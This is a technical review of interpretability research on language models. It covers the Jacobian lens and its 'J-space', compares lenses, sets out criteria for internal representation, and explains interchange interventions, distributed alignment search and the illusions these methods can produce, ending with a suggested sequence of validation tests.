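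Neurons selected by both their activating text and their output labels may be better for steering than for detection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons selected this way generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. A trained classifier has an advantage at detection because it can combine the whole activation and cancel noise, while a neuron's input weights were set by training the model to predict text.

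## The Jacobian lens: naming activations by the words they make likelier

Shone and Dunlap could label neurons by what they write because the Jacobian lens (J-lens) turns any vector in the residual stream into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in July and tested it mostly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. J-lens labels come from derivatives of the output, so they describe influence. If the lens gives "spider" for an activation, moving activations in that direction makes the model more likely to say "spider", on average over many texts. Concluding that the model has a spider in mind is a claim about content and needs separate evidence, which some of the experiments provide.

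### From Jacobians to words

A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t alters the final activation at the same position and, through attention, at every later position t′. For each pair of positions, a Jacobian describes the response. Gurnee and colleagues computed these Jacobians on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data, and averaged them over all pairs and prompts:

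J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last steps, a normalisation and the output matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with h, so the vector is a reading direction. It is also roughly the average gradient of that token's logit.

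The matrix J_ℓ is needed because different layers can store the same information in different places. Suppose the later layers swap an activation's two entries, and the output matrix then takes the logit of "dog" from the first entry and the logit of "cat" from the second. The activation (3, 1) becomes (1, 3), so "cat" has the higher logit. J_ℓ includes the swap, so the Jacobian lens correctly gives "cat", while the logit lens applies the output matrix directly to (3, 1) and gives "dog".

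### What an average can hide

Averaging over contexts is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in any one context. It can also hide influence completely. Suppose an output is y = ch, where h is one number in the activation and the context sets c to +1 or −1, equally often. The derivative of y with respect to h is c, so raising h by one raises y by one in half the contexts and lowers it by one in the other half. The average derivative is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so an averaged lens shows no effect.

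Real models come close to this. Shafran and Geva found that the same vector could promote a concept in one prompt and suppress it in another. Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like features that copy whatever word the context supplies, so each feature would have only a small average effect on each of many words.

A J-lens vector that promotes a word on average can also help the model avoid saying that word. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either that country or a different one. They then ablated the "France" vector between 38 and 54 per cent of the way through the network. The model could still name France when asked to, but when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often as before.

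### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The tuned lens, an older alternative, also uses a matrix for each layer, but researchers train each matrix to match the model's output. The three lenses give different results on a two-step question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". Depths are percentages of the way through the network.

| Lens | What replaces the later layers | Top readouts on the question |
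|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Fragments of words before 58%, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | A map trained to predict the output | "red" from 38% onwards |
| J-lens | The averaged Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediates, and the J-lens identified them most reliably on all six. Its advantage over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger for the other four kinds. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens vector of the intermediate changed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding vector from either other lens.

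The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength. A lens can predict the output well without describing the activation. In early layers, for example, the tuned lens's matrix was nearly the identity, and its advantage at prediction came from a constant term that does not depend on the activation.

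Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, explains the difference by contrasting regressions with derivatives. A regression estimates what the final layer will contain when the current activation represents basketball, so it also picks up related ideas that later layers will compute. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny push, which is too small to trigger that computation. Under the Gaussian identity described earlier, both would give the same slope, so the difference in practice suggests that real activations violate its assumptions, although the tuned lens also has a different training target.

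Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens to its use of later positions. After "Michael Jordan", "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon after. Versions of the J-lens that used just the current position beat the logit lens only slightly.

### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than each activation has entries, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce almost any activation. To pick out a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues allow only k vectors at a time, each with a non-negative weight. The J-space is the set of activations that such combinations can produce. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set, and subtracting it from the activation gives the remainder.

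For example, suppose the only J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). With k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays. The nearest point to the activation (2, 1) is (2, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). With k = 2, the whole activation is in the J-space. The split therefore depends on k, and the remainder can contain a J-lens vector, as it does when k = 1.

Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to at most 25. Up to about that number, adding a J-lens vector typically improved the reconstruction of an activation more than adding a random direction did. At this setting, J-lens vectors explained at most 10 per cent more of the variance in activations than random directions did.

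Readouts were coherent only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Readouts from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly gave the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between the workspace, after global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes. They argue that the J-space does much of what the brain's workspace does but shares only some of its architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

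### Splitting a concept into two parts

The J-space holds only a small part of an activation, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the large remainder matters more. They split vectors for whole concepts into these two parts and swapped each part separately.

In their basic swap, they measure how much of the source vector and of the target vector the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. If the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7). When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and had silently chosen soccer, swapping the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors made it report rugby.

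For the split, they computed concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. With k = 16, the J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance.

The researchers ran a similar test on two-step reasoning. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to work out "spider" before it can answer "8". For each unstated intermediate, such as "spider", they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. With k = 25, the J-space component held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

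| What they swapped | Target word among top five reports | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values in every layer. This removed most of the remainder's effect, which suggests that the remainder had worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

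In the report experiment, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59 and 5 per cent therefore compare the parts at equal length and do not measure how much each contributes at its natural size. A related experiment makes this limitation less worrying. When the researchers injected a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

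Swapping one part also leaves the other representing the original concept. The experiments show which part has more influence when the two conflict, and holding the J-space coordinates fixed keeps the original concept in place throughout. They do not show that the remainder contains no usable information about the concept.

### Results the construction does and does not predict

Some of these results are likely because of how the J-lens is built. Researchers find J-lens vectors by their average effect on words, so swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" ought to favour the word "Rugby". Unsurprisingly, the part of a concept vector made of J-lens vectors also changes reports more than an equally long remainder does. In Gao and colleagues' steering vectors, a small part chosen by gradients similarly produced almost all of the effect on answer letters.

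Gurnee and colleagues found that the next MLP layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and took this as structural evidence that the model broadcasts them. But the method itself would lead us to expect some amplification, because an averaged Jacobian is weighted toward directions that later layers respond to strongly.

In one two-step example, replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer from "8" to "6". The construction explains why the "ant" vector promotes the word "ant", but not why the answer became "6". The answer can change with the animal only if later layers use the vector as information about which animal it is, which makes it used content in the sense defined at the start. In another example, the model planned to end a couplet with "fight". Replacing the "fight" vector with the "light" vector also changed the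 word before the rhyme, so that "coming fight" became "morning light".

To check whether the "ant" vector happens to contain some of "6", the researchers swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first. Nanda considers a subtler possibility, that the output vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. Swapping the country would then partly swap the answer, with no second step of reasoning. The timing is evidence against this too, although Nanda notes that in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some prompts.

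On the arithmetic problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens readouts of Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21 at about 71 per cent of the network's depth, 42 at about 79 per cent and 49 near the end. To check this without relying on J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues changed each intermediate value by adding a difference of mean activations. Each change affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown that number.

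The model can also use a single vector to answer different questions. Swapping the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. They tended to fail when the original concept appeared only weakly in the readout. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words.

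### Spanish, French and four kinds of task

The clearest evidence that a readable concept can go unused comes from passages whose language is obvious but never stated. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight such passages and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched language partway through. In every case they swapped the J-lens vectors of the true language and another language at the question's tokens. The table shows one Spanish passage with the Spanish and French vectors swapped.

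| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch language? | Yes | Yes |

Gurnee and colleagues call the three middle questions, from the author to the currency, flexible inference. Across the eight passages, reports and flexible inferences changed with the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection of a language switch barely changed. Yet the language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four kinds of task.

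A readout of "Spanish" therefore does not show that the model is using that vector for the task. The failed swap also does not show that the model ignores the language when it continues the passage, since it could hardly write fluent Spanish without using that information in some form. *J-Space* interprets the result as two routes for using the same fact, with the swap disrupting only one. The probing studies raised the same argument about other copies, but the evidence here is better because the same change to the same vectors worked on some tasks and failed on others.

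Of the two unaffected tasks, continuing the passage is more informative than detecting a language switch. The researchers changed vectors only at the question's tokens, so the model could still read the language from the passage itself. This was also true when it had to name the language, yet its answer followed the swap, so the contrast with continuation is meaningful. In the detection task, the passage was in Spanish with one French sentence, and exchanging the two languages would still leave a passage with two languages. "Yes" might therefore be the right answer even if the model relied on the changed vectors.

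### Line width and other content the lens misses

A companion experiment shows the opposite case, in which a model uses information that the lens does not display. To continue text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model such passages and asked it to continue the text, state the line width, or give the first letter of the width written as a word. The swap replaced each number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties.

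| Task | Number words in the readouts | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Correct line break | Same line break |
| State the width | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The same pattern held over eleven passages. It is unsurprising that the swap left the line break unchanged, because it had almost nothing to exchange when the readouts contained no number. But the model broke lines correctly without any readable number, so it must have had information about the width in a form that the lens did not show. The absence of number words in the readout would therefore have been poor evidence that the model was not tracking the width.

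The first-letter task is the harder test for the lens because the model never had to say a number. The way the lens is constructed therefore does not imply that changing "forty" to "sixty" would turn F into S. The result suggests that the model put the width into the J-space because the question required a further step.

Readouts can also name something that is not true of the input. When the researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the readouts. The instruction barely changed the reading of a probe for real Python code, built with its J-space component removed, whereas real Python moved it by several standard deviations. By contrast, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated the matching probe, but "past" stayed far down the list of readouts. The probes tracked properties of the text better than the lens did,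 while the lens was better at tracking what the model had been told to think about.

To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on math word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, perhaps because the written steps replaced some of the information it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

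They describe the unaffected tasks as automatic and the others as flexible, and admit they cannot yet predict which kind a new task will be. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model. But under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

### Limits of a one-word label

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary and appeared in the readouts as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tried a "template lens". They averaged activations from passages where a given word was about to appear, subtracted the average for other words, and multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix. This is essentially the formula for the best linear probe, and they expected it to resemble the J-lens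 because of the Gaussian identity. The template lens could read "blackmail" whole. They could also use it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together whether the model is computing how many legs a spider has or recalling a sentence about eight spiders. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense to them, and they do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or content they failed to recognise. They also have no principled way to distinguish a concept the model is using in its reasoning from a word it is about to output.

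Nanda has reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, and accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. Nanda is less sure about the detailed properties of the J-space and takes no firm position on the comparison with a global workspace. The review treats the J-space as an approximation to this working memory that will probably miss some concepts and include some false positives.

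Nanda also expects errors in J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for readouts. If a vector points only partly along the model's own direction for a concept, ablating it removes only part of the concept. Strengthening an intervention to compensate also adds more of the vector's unrelated part. A failed swap may therefore reflect an inaccurate vector, which is another reason not to treat failed swaps on numbers as evidence that the model reasons about numbers elsewhere.

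### A failed replication and three revisions

In an informal replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the logit lens predicted the next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer the two were nearly equal, with the correct token's typical rank at 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

This is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it seems, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The replication's second test is more relevant because the J-lens averages over later positions, yet it also did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens. But neither test looked for the unstated intermediates that the J-lens is supposed to reveal, and GPT-2 may do little of the multi-step reasoning that produces them. The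 replication does show that the J-lens does not improve on the logit lens for every model and purpose.

The replication also points to a problem with the average, which a few positions can dominate. If the derivative is 0.1 at 99 positions and 50 at one, the average is about 0.6, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the one position. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens.

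Yan and colleagues found this kind of concentration in Qwen3-8B, where a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. They treated the large Jacobians as the useful ones. Keeping only the largest 20 per cent raised their average score for finding known intermediates across six tasks from 18.7 to 22.1, but did not help on two-step facts. Keeping only the largest 1 per cent lowered the average to 16.5.

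*R-lens* describes another revision, which changes how the derivatives are computed by using the backward-pass rules behind *RelP*, such as treating the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. This is meant to stop errors from building up on the way back to the early layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. Ablating R-lens vectors for the intermediates also reduced accuracy more than ablating J-lens vectors in most of the models tested. In the smallest models, however, the R-lens readouts were no better than those of the J-lens.

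Gurnee and colleagues left open whether early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or the J-lens fails to read them. These results suggest that at least some of the apparent emptiness comes from the lens. The supposed workspace may therefore appear to start at about 38 per cent of the network's depth partly because of the method. However, Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this starting point without the lens. When they fed the model a blend of two country names, activations began to settle sharply on one or the other at around the same depth.

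Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined several of these ideas in the J++ lens. They grouped the activations at each layer into clusters, computed a Jacobian for each cluster, and combined the Jacobians using learned weights. The weights mostly discarded clusters that gave poor readouts. They also used the R-lens's backward pass and filtered out spurious tokens. In their tests, the J++ lens found intermediates more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

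The J++ lens is still a single matrix per layer, so it cannot fully solve the problem in y = ch. Suppose the clusters separated the contexts where c is +1 from those where c is −1. Weighting the clusters equally would again give an average slope of zero. Discarding one cluster would give a slope of +1 or −1, which is correct in half of the contexts and has the wrong sign in the rest.

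## Testing content and influence together

Swapping the J-lens vectors for two countries changed several of Claude's answers to match the swap. This is better evidence that the model uses the content those vectors encode than a probe or a steering effect alone. It is less clear how much evidence would be enough. Philosophers have proposed criteria for when part of a network represents something, and interpretability researchers have developed tests that read a variable and change it in one step. A direction can pass these tests even when the network never uses it in the way the results suggest.

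### Criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property, such as a noun's number, while a model performs a task. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding gives a test for each criterion and offers the three as building blocks for a theory rather than a full definition.

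For information, a probe that succeeds on held-out data is enough. Its average error (cross-entropy loss) sets a minimum for the mutual information I(Z; h), which is how much the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − probe's loss

H(Z) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the activation. If half of all subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about number.

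To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change the activation so that probes for that property become less certain while the outputs of probes for other properties barely change. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in the way expected from losing it. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If it uses the subject's number to choose the verb, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50 per cent. A shift to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would also be a large change, but it would not show that the model had been using number.

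Misrepresentation helps explain a model's errors. If BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, it may be representing "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun should correct the error.

Nobody can run these tests in full, because they would require checking every plausible probe and every other property. Harding suggests training several probes as a sample and comparing the side effects of a change with those of random changes of the same size.

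*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting an internal representation as a model's belief that a statement is true. The criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that readings are mostly right about settled facts the model should know. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to the data for a published truth probe, and its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

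Coherence means that readings fit together logically, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out true. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either odd or even, so "odd" and "even" should not both come out true. But a direction that tracked what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one that tracked truth.

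Uniformity means that one method of reading works across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against it, since the apparent truth direction can differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. They describe uniformity as a practical requirement, so a model that failed it might still track truth, but in ways that vary more from case to case.

Testing whether a model uses a direction is harder when the direction represents truth than when it represents grammar. If a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should change the advice. But a model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, so the predicted output depends on the model's goal.

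### Whether information alone is enough

Some theories of representation require only information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that starts from cases such as smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. On such a theory, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. This view has some merit, because a thermometer indicates the temperature whether or not anyone looks at it, and what it indicates does not depend on a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to Harding's criteria partly because they depend on a task, which makes claims about representation less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a model's successes and failures.

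The main problem with counting information alone is that networks carry so much of it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives every input a different activation at every layer. In principle, a powerful enough decoder could therefore recover any property of the text from an untrained network. An informational theory has to limit the decoder, or it implies that the untrained network represents every such property. Researchers disagree about the limit. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes the more common preference for simple probes and the opposing argument that complex ones are better because they estimate mutual information more closely.

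In the three-number network described earlier, A carries the concept z but has no effect on the output. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about whether A represents z. Explaining behaviour requires the stricter sense of "represents", in which the model must use the information, because otherwise we can't claim that the model would have failed without it.

### Interchange interventions

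An interchange intervention tests in a single experiment whether a network encodes a piece of information and whether it uses that information. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might add the ones digits, record whether to carry a one, and then add the tens digits and the carry. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so if the algorithm works on 27 + 64 but takes its carry from 18 + 11, it answers 81 instead of 91.

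The researcher then does the same to the network. They run it on both sums, take the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry in the second run, copy it into the first run, and check whether the answer is 81. The input whose run receives the copied value is called the base, and the other is called the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such pairs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

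This form of patching tests for a specific answer, 81. If the copied part held no information about the carry, or if later layers did not use it, the answer should still be 91. Damage to the activation might change the answer, but would be unlikely to change it to 81.

Since a variable may lie along a direction and not in a single entry, researchers often look for it with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix, swaps the first few entries of the result between the two runs, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions on many pairs. The researchers then measure IIA on new pairs. If the swap involves only one entry, it amounts to

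h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v

where v is a direction of length one. DAS uses v both to read and to write. The dot product measures how far the source differs from the base along v, and the result moves the base by that amount.

### A direction that passes for the wrong reason

In the three-number network, A and C equal z, B is always 0, and the output is y = C + 2B. The obvious algorithm is y = z. Suppose DAS returns the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one. The base has z = −1, so its activation is (−1, 0, −1), and the source has z = +1, so its activation is (1, 0, 1). The two differ by (2, 0, 2), and the swap adds the part of this difference that lies along the direction, which is (1, 1, 0). The base becomes (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to +1, as it would under y = z.

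The opposite swap also works, and swaps between inputs with the same z change nothing, so the IIA is 100 per cent. But A has no effect on the output, and B holds no information about z. The swap copies z from A into B, a route the network never uses by itself. C, which does carry z to the output, still has its old value of −1.

| Test | A | B | C | (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe along it recovers z | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
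| Moving along it changes y | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping along it gives the predicted y | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing it changes y | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, removing the activation's component along (1, 1, 0) leaves (z/2, −z/2, z), which gives y = 0, so the direction even appears to be necessary. Many other directions also pass every swap, namely any direction (a, b, c) of length one for which (a + c)(2b + c) = 1.

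Intervening on A and B together shows the problem. Copying both from the source changes the base to (1, 0, −1) and leaves the output at −1. Setting both to zero leaves y = z.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They build such a direction from two others at right angles:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Like A, the disconnected direction has different values on the two prompts but cannot affect the output. Like B, the dormant direction can affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. The paper argues that such pairs are likely to occur in the hidden neurons of MLP layers. These neurons affect the rest of the model only through one matrix, which maps many directions to zero. The information can bypass the layer through the residual stream, as C bypasses A and B.

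Makelov and colleagues found a case of this on the names task, in which a model has to work out who received something. Using DAS, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode where the names were in the sentence, although earlier research had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also used DAS to find a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported the residual stream direction.

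They describe a related problem with editing facts. A patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit to a layer's weights, so an edit can change a model's output about a fact by activating a dormant route, even if the layer does not store the fact. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

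A small change to the three-number network shows how a good explanation could look like an illusion. Suppose B is z − t, where t is another variable that equals z on every prompt in the study. B is then 0 on all of those prompts, so (1, 1, 0) meets the definition of an illusion. Yet changing z while holding t fixed would change A and B by equal amounts, so (1, 1, 0) is the direction in which the network writes z.

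Makelov and colleagues accept that an illusion can also be described as two directions that both carry the variable and cancel out. In the three-number network, 2B equals (A + B) − (A − B), and both bracketed terms equal z. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such cancelling pairs. Researchers cannot distinguish the two accounts from the geometry on the original prompts, but they might be able to with new prompts. If z and t differ on some of these, B will move away from 0, and the researcher can check whether the output changes with it.

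### When the map does the work

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to isolate the variable. Some concepts may have a more complicated form, which is a reason to allow non-linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, the test becomes trivial, because every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

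- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every input has a different activation at each layer.
- At each layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.

Under these conditions, the map can act as a lookup table. The activations identify the base and the source, and the map can assign each combination an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

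Experiments show that maps like this can be learned. One small network was given two pairs of items and answered yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially at the third layer, which seemed to show where information about each pair became hard to use. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even on untrained networks.

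On the names task, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, although those models could not do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

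The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn that map from limited data. IIA was low when the names in the test set did not appear in the training set, so testing on new material can expose some of these maps. In the experiment with pairs of items, non-linear maps also never exceeded about 50 per cent IIA for an algorithm that copied the first item into an intermediate variable. Sutter and colleagues think that their maps were too small to do better.

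Another reply is to allow only simple maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this choice to which operations on a network can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. That supports starting with linear maps, though researchers who look only for linear variables are unlikely to find other kinds. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using only linear maps if there is reason to think the concept is linear.

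### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". They trained a map that rotated the activation and then applied a general linear map to two dimensions of the result. With this map, swapping the subject's gender strongly changed whether Pythia-1B preferred singular or plural verbs. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

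The extra freedom matters because a general linear map can read along one vector, w, and write along another, u:

h′ = h_base + (w · (h_source − h_base)) u, with w · u = 1

Suppose the activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and n is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). If we read gender along w = (1, 0) and write it along u = (1, 1), copying gender from "the woman" to "the man" produces (1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. A rotation must read and write along the same vector. If that vector is (1, 1) scaled to length one, the swap reaches only (0, 0), halfway between singular and plural. But rotations are not always safe, and the paper proves a similar result for them under stricter conditions.

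The model normally uses the number direction in this example, unlike B. The swap can therefore produce an activation much like those from ordinary plural sentences, so checking whether activations look natural may not detect the swap.

The carry in two-digit addition is a plausible variable, unlike the gender rule, which nobody would propose as an account of English. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations had failed to find the carry, but the more flexible map succeeded. However, removing the map's two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Within those dimensions, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. Both groups of sums lay in the region where the model's answer stayed the same. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced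 the matching verb.

This is good evidence that the map did not find the model's own carry variable. Llama may still have one, since it might represent the carry non-linearly. Later layers may also have compensated for the removal, as the paper acknowledges. The angle between the directions alone would be weaker evidence, because the best directions for reading and changing a real concept can also be far apart.

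### A sequence of tests

Each of the following steps can rule out a particular mistake, but no single test settles whether a network uses a direction to represent a concept.

1. Before running anything, state the layer, the token position, the range of inputs, the algorithm and the output that each swap should produce. Otherwise almost any change in the output can seem to confirm the claim.
2. Train a probe on examples in which the concept varies independently of others, and test it on new formats, subjects and negated sentences. This rules out directions that hold no readable information, such as B, and probes that have learned a correlated property. Mueller and colleagues found that most methods, including probes, became worse at isolating a concept once its correlation with another in the training data exceeded about 0.5.
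3. Swap the whole component that contains the direction, such as an MLP layer's neurons, between matched inputs. If the full swap does nothing but a swap along one direction inside it works, the direction may combine a disconnected part with a dormant one, as (1, 1, 0) does.
4. Swap along the direction alone, using the simplest map that works, and check for the exact output predicted in the first step. This rules out information that has no effect, such as A, and most general damage.
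5. Train the same kind of map on a randomised copy of the network and on an algorithm that the network should not implement, like the gender rule. If these also succeed, the original success says little about the network. Testing the original map on words that were absent from its training helps rule out a lookup table.
6. Measure what else the swap changes, because a direction that reads cleanly can still have side effects, as Mueller and colleagues' SAE features did.
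7. Remove the whole subspace that the map uses, and check whether the model fails on the inputs that need the concept but not on others. This can expose a route that exists only during the intervention. If the model does not fail, a backup copy or compensation by later layers is still possible.
8. Look for inputs on which the remaining explanations predict different outputs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them. Gao and colleagues' reassignment of the answer letters was a test of this kind.

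## What each kind of evidence supports in a safety claim

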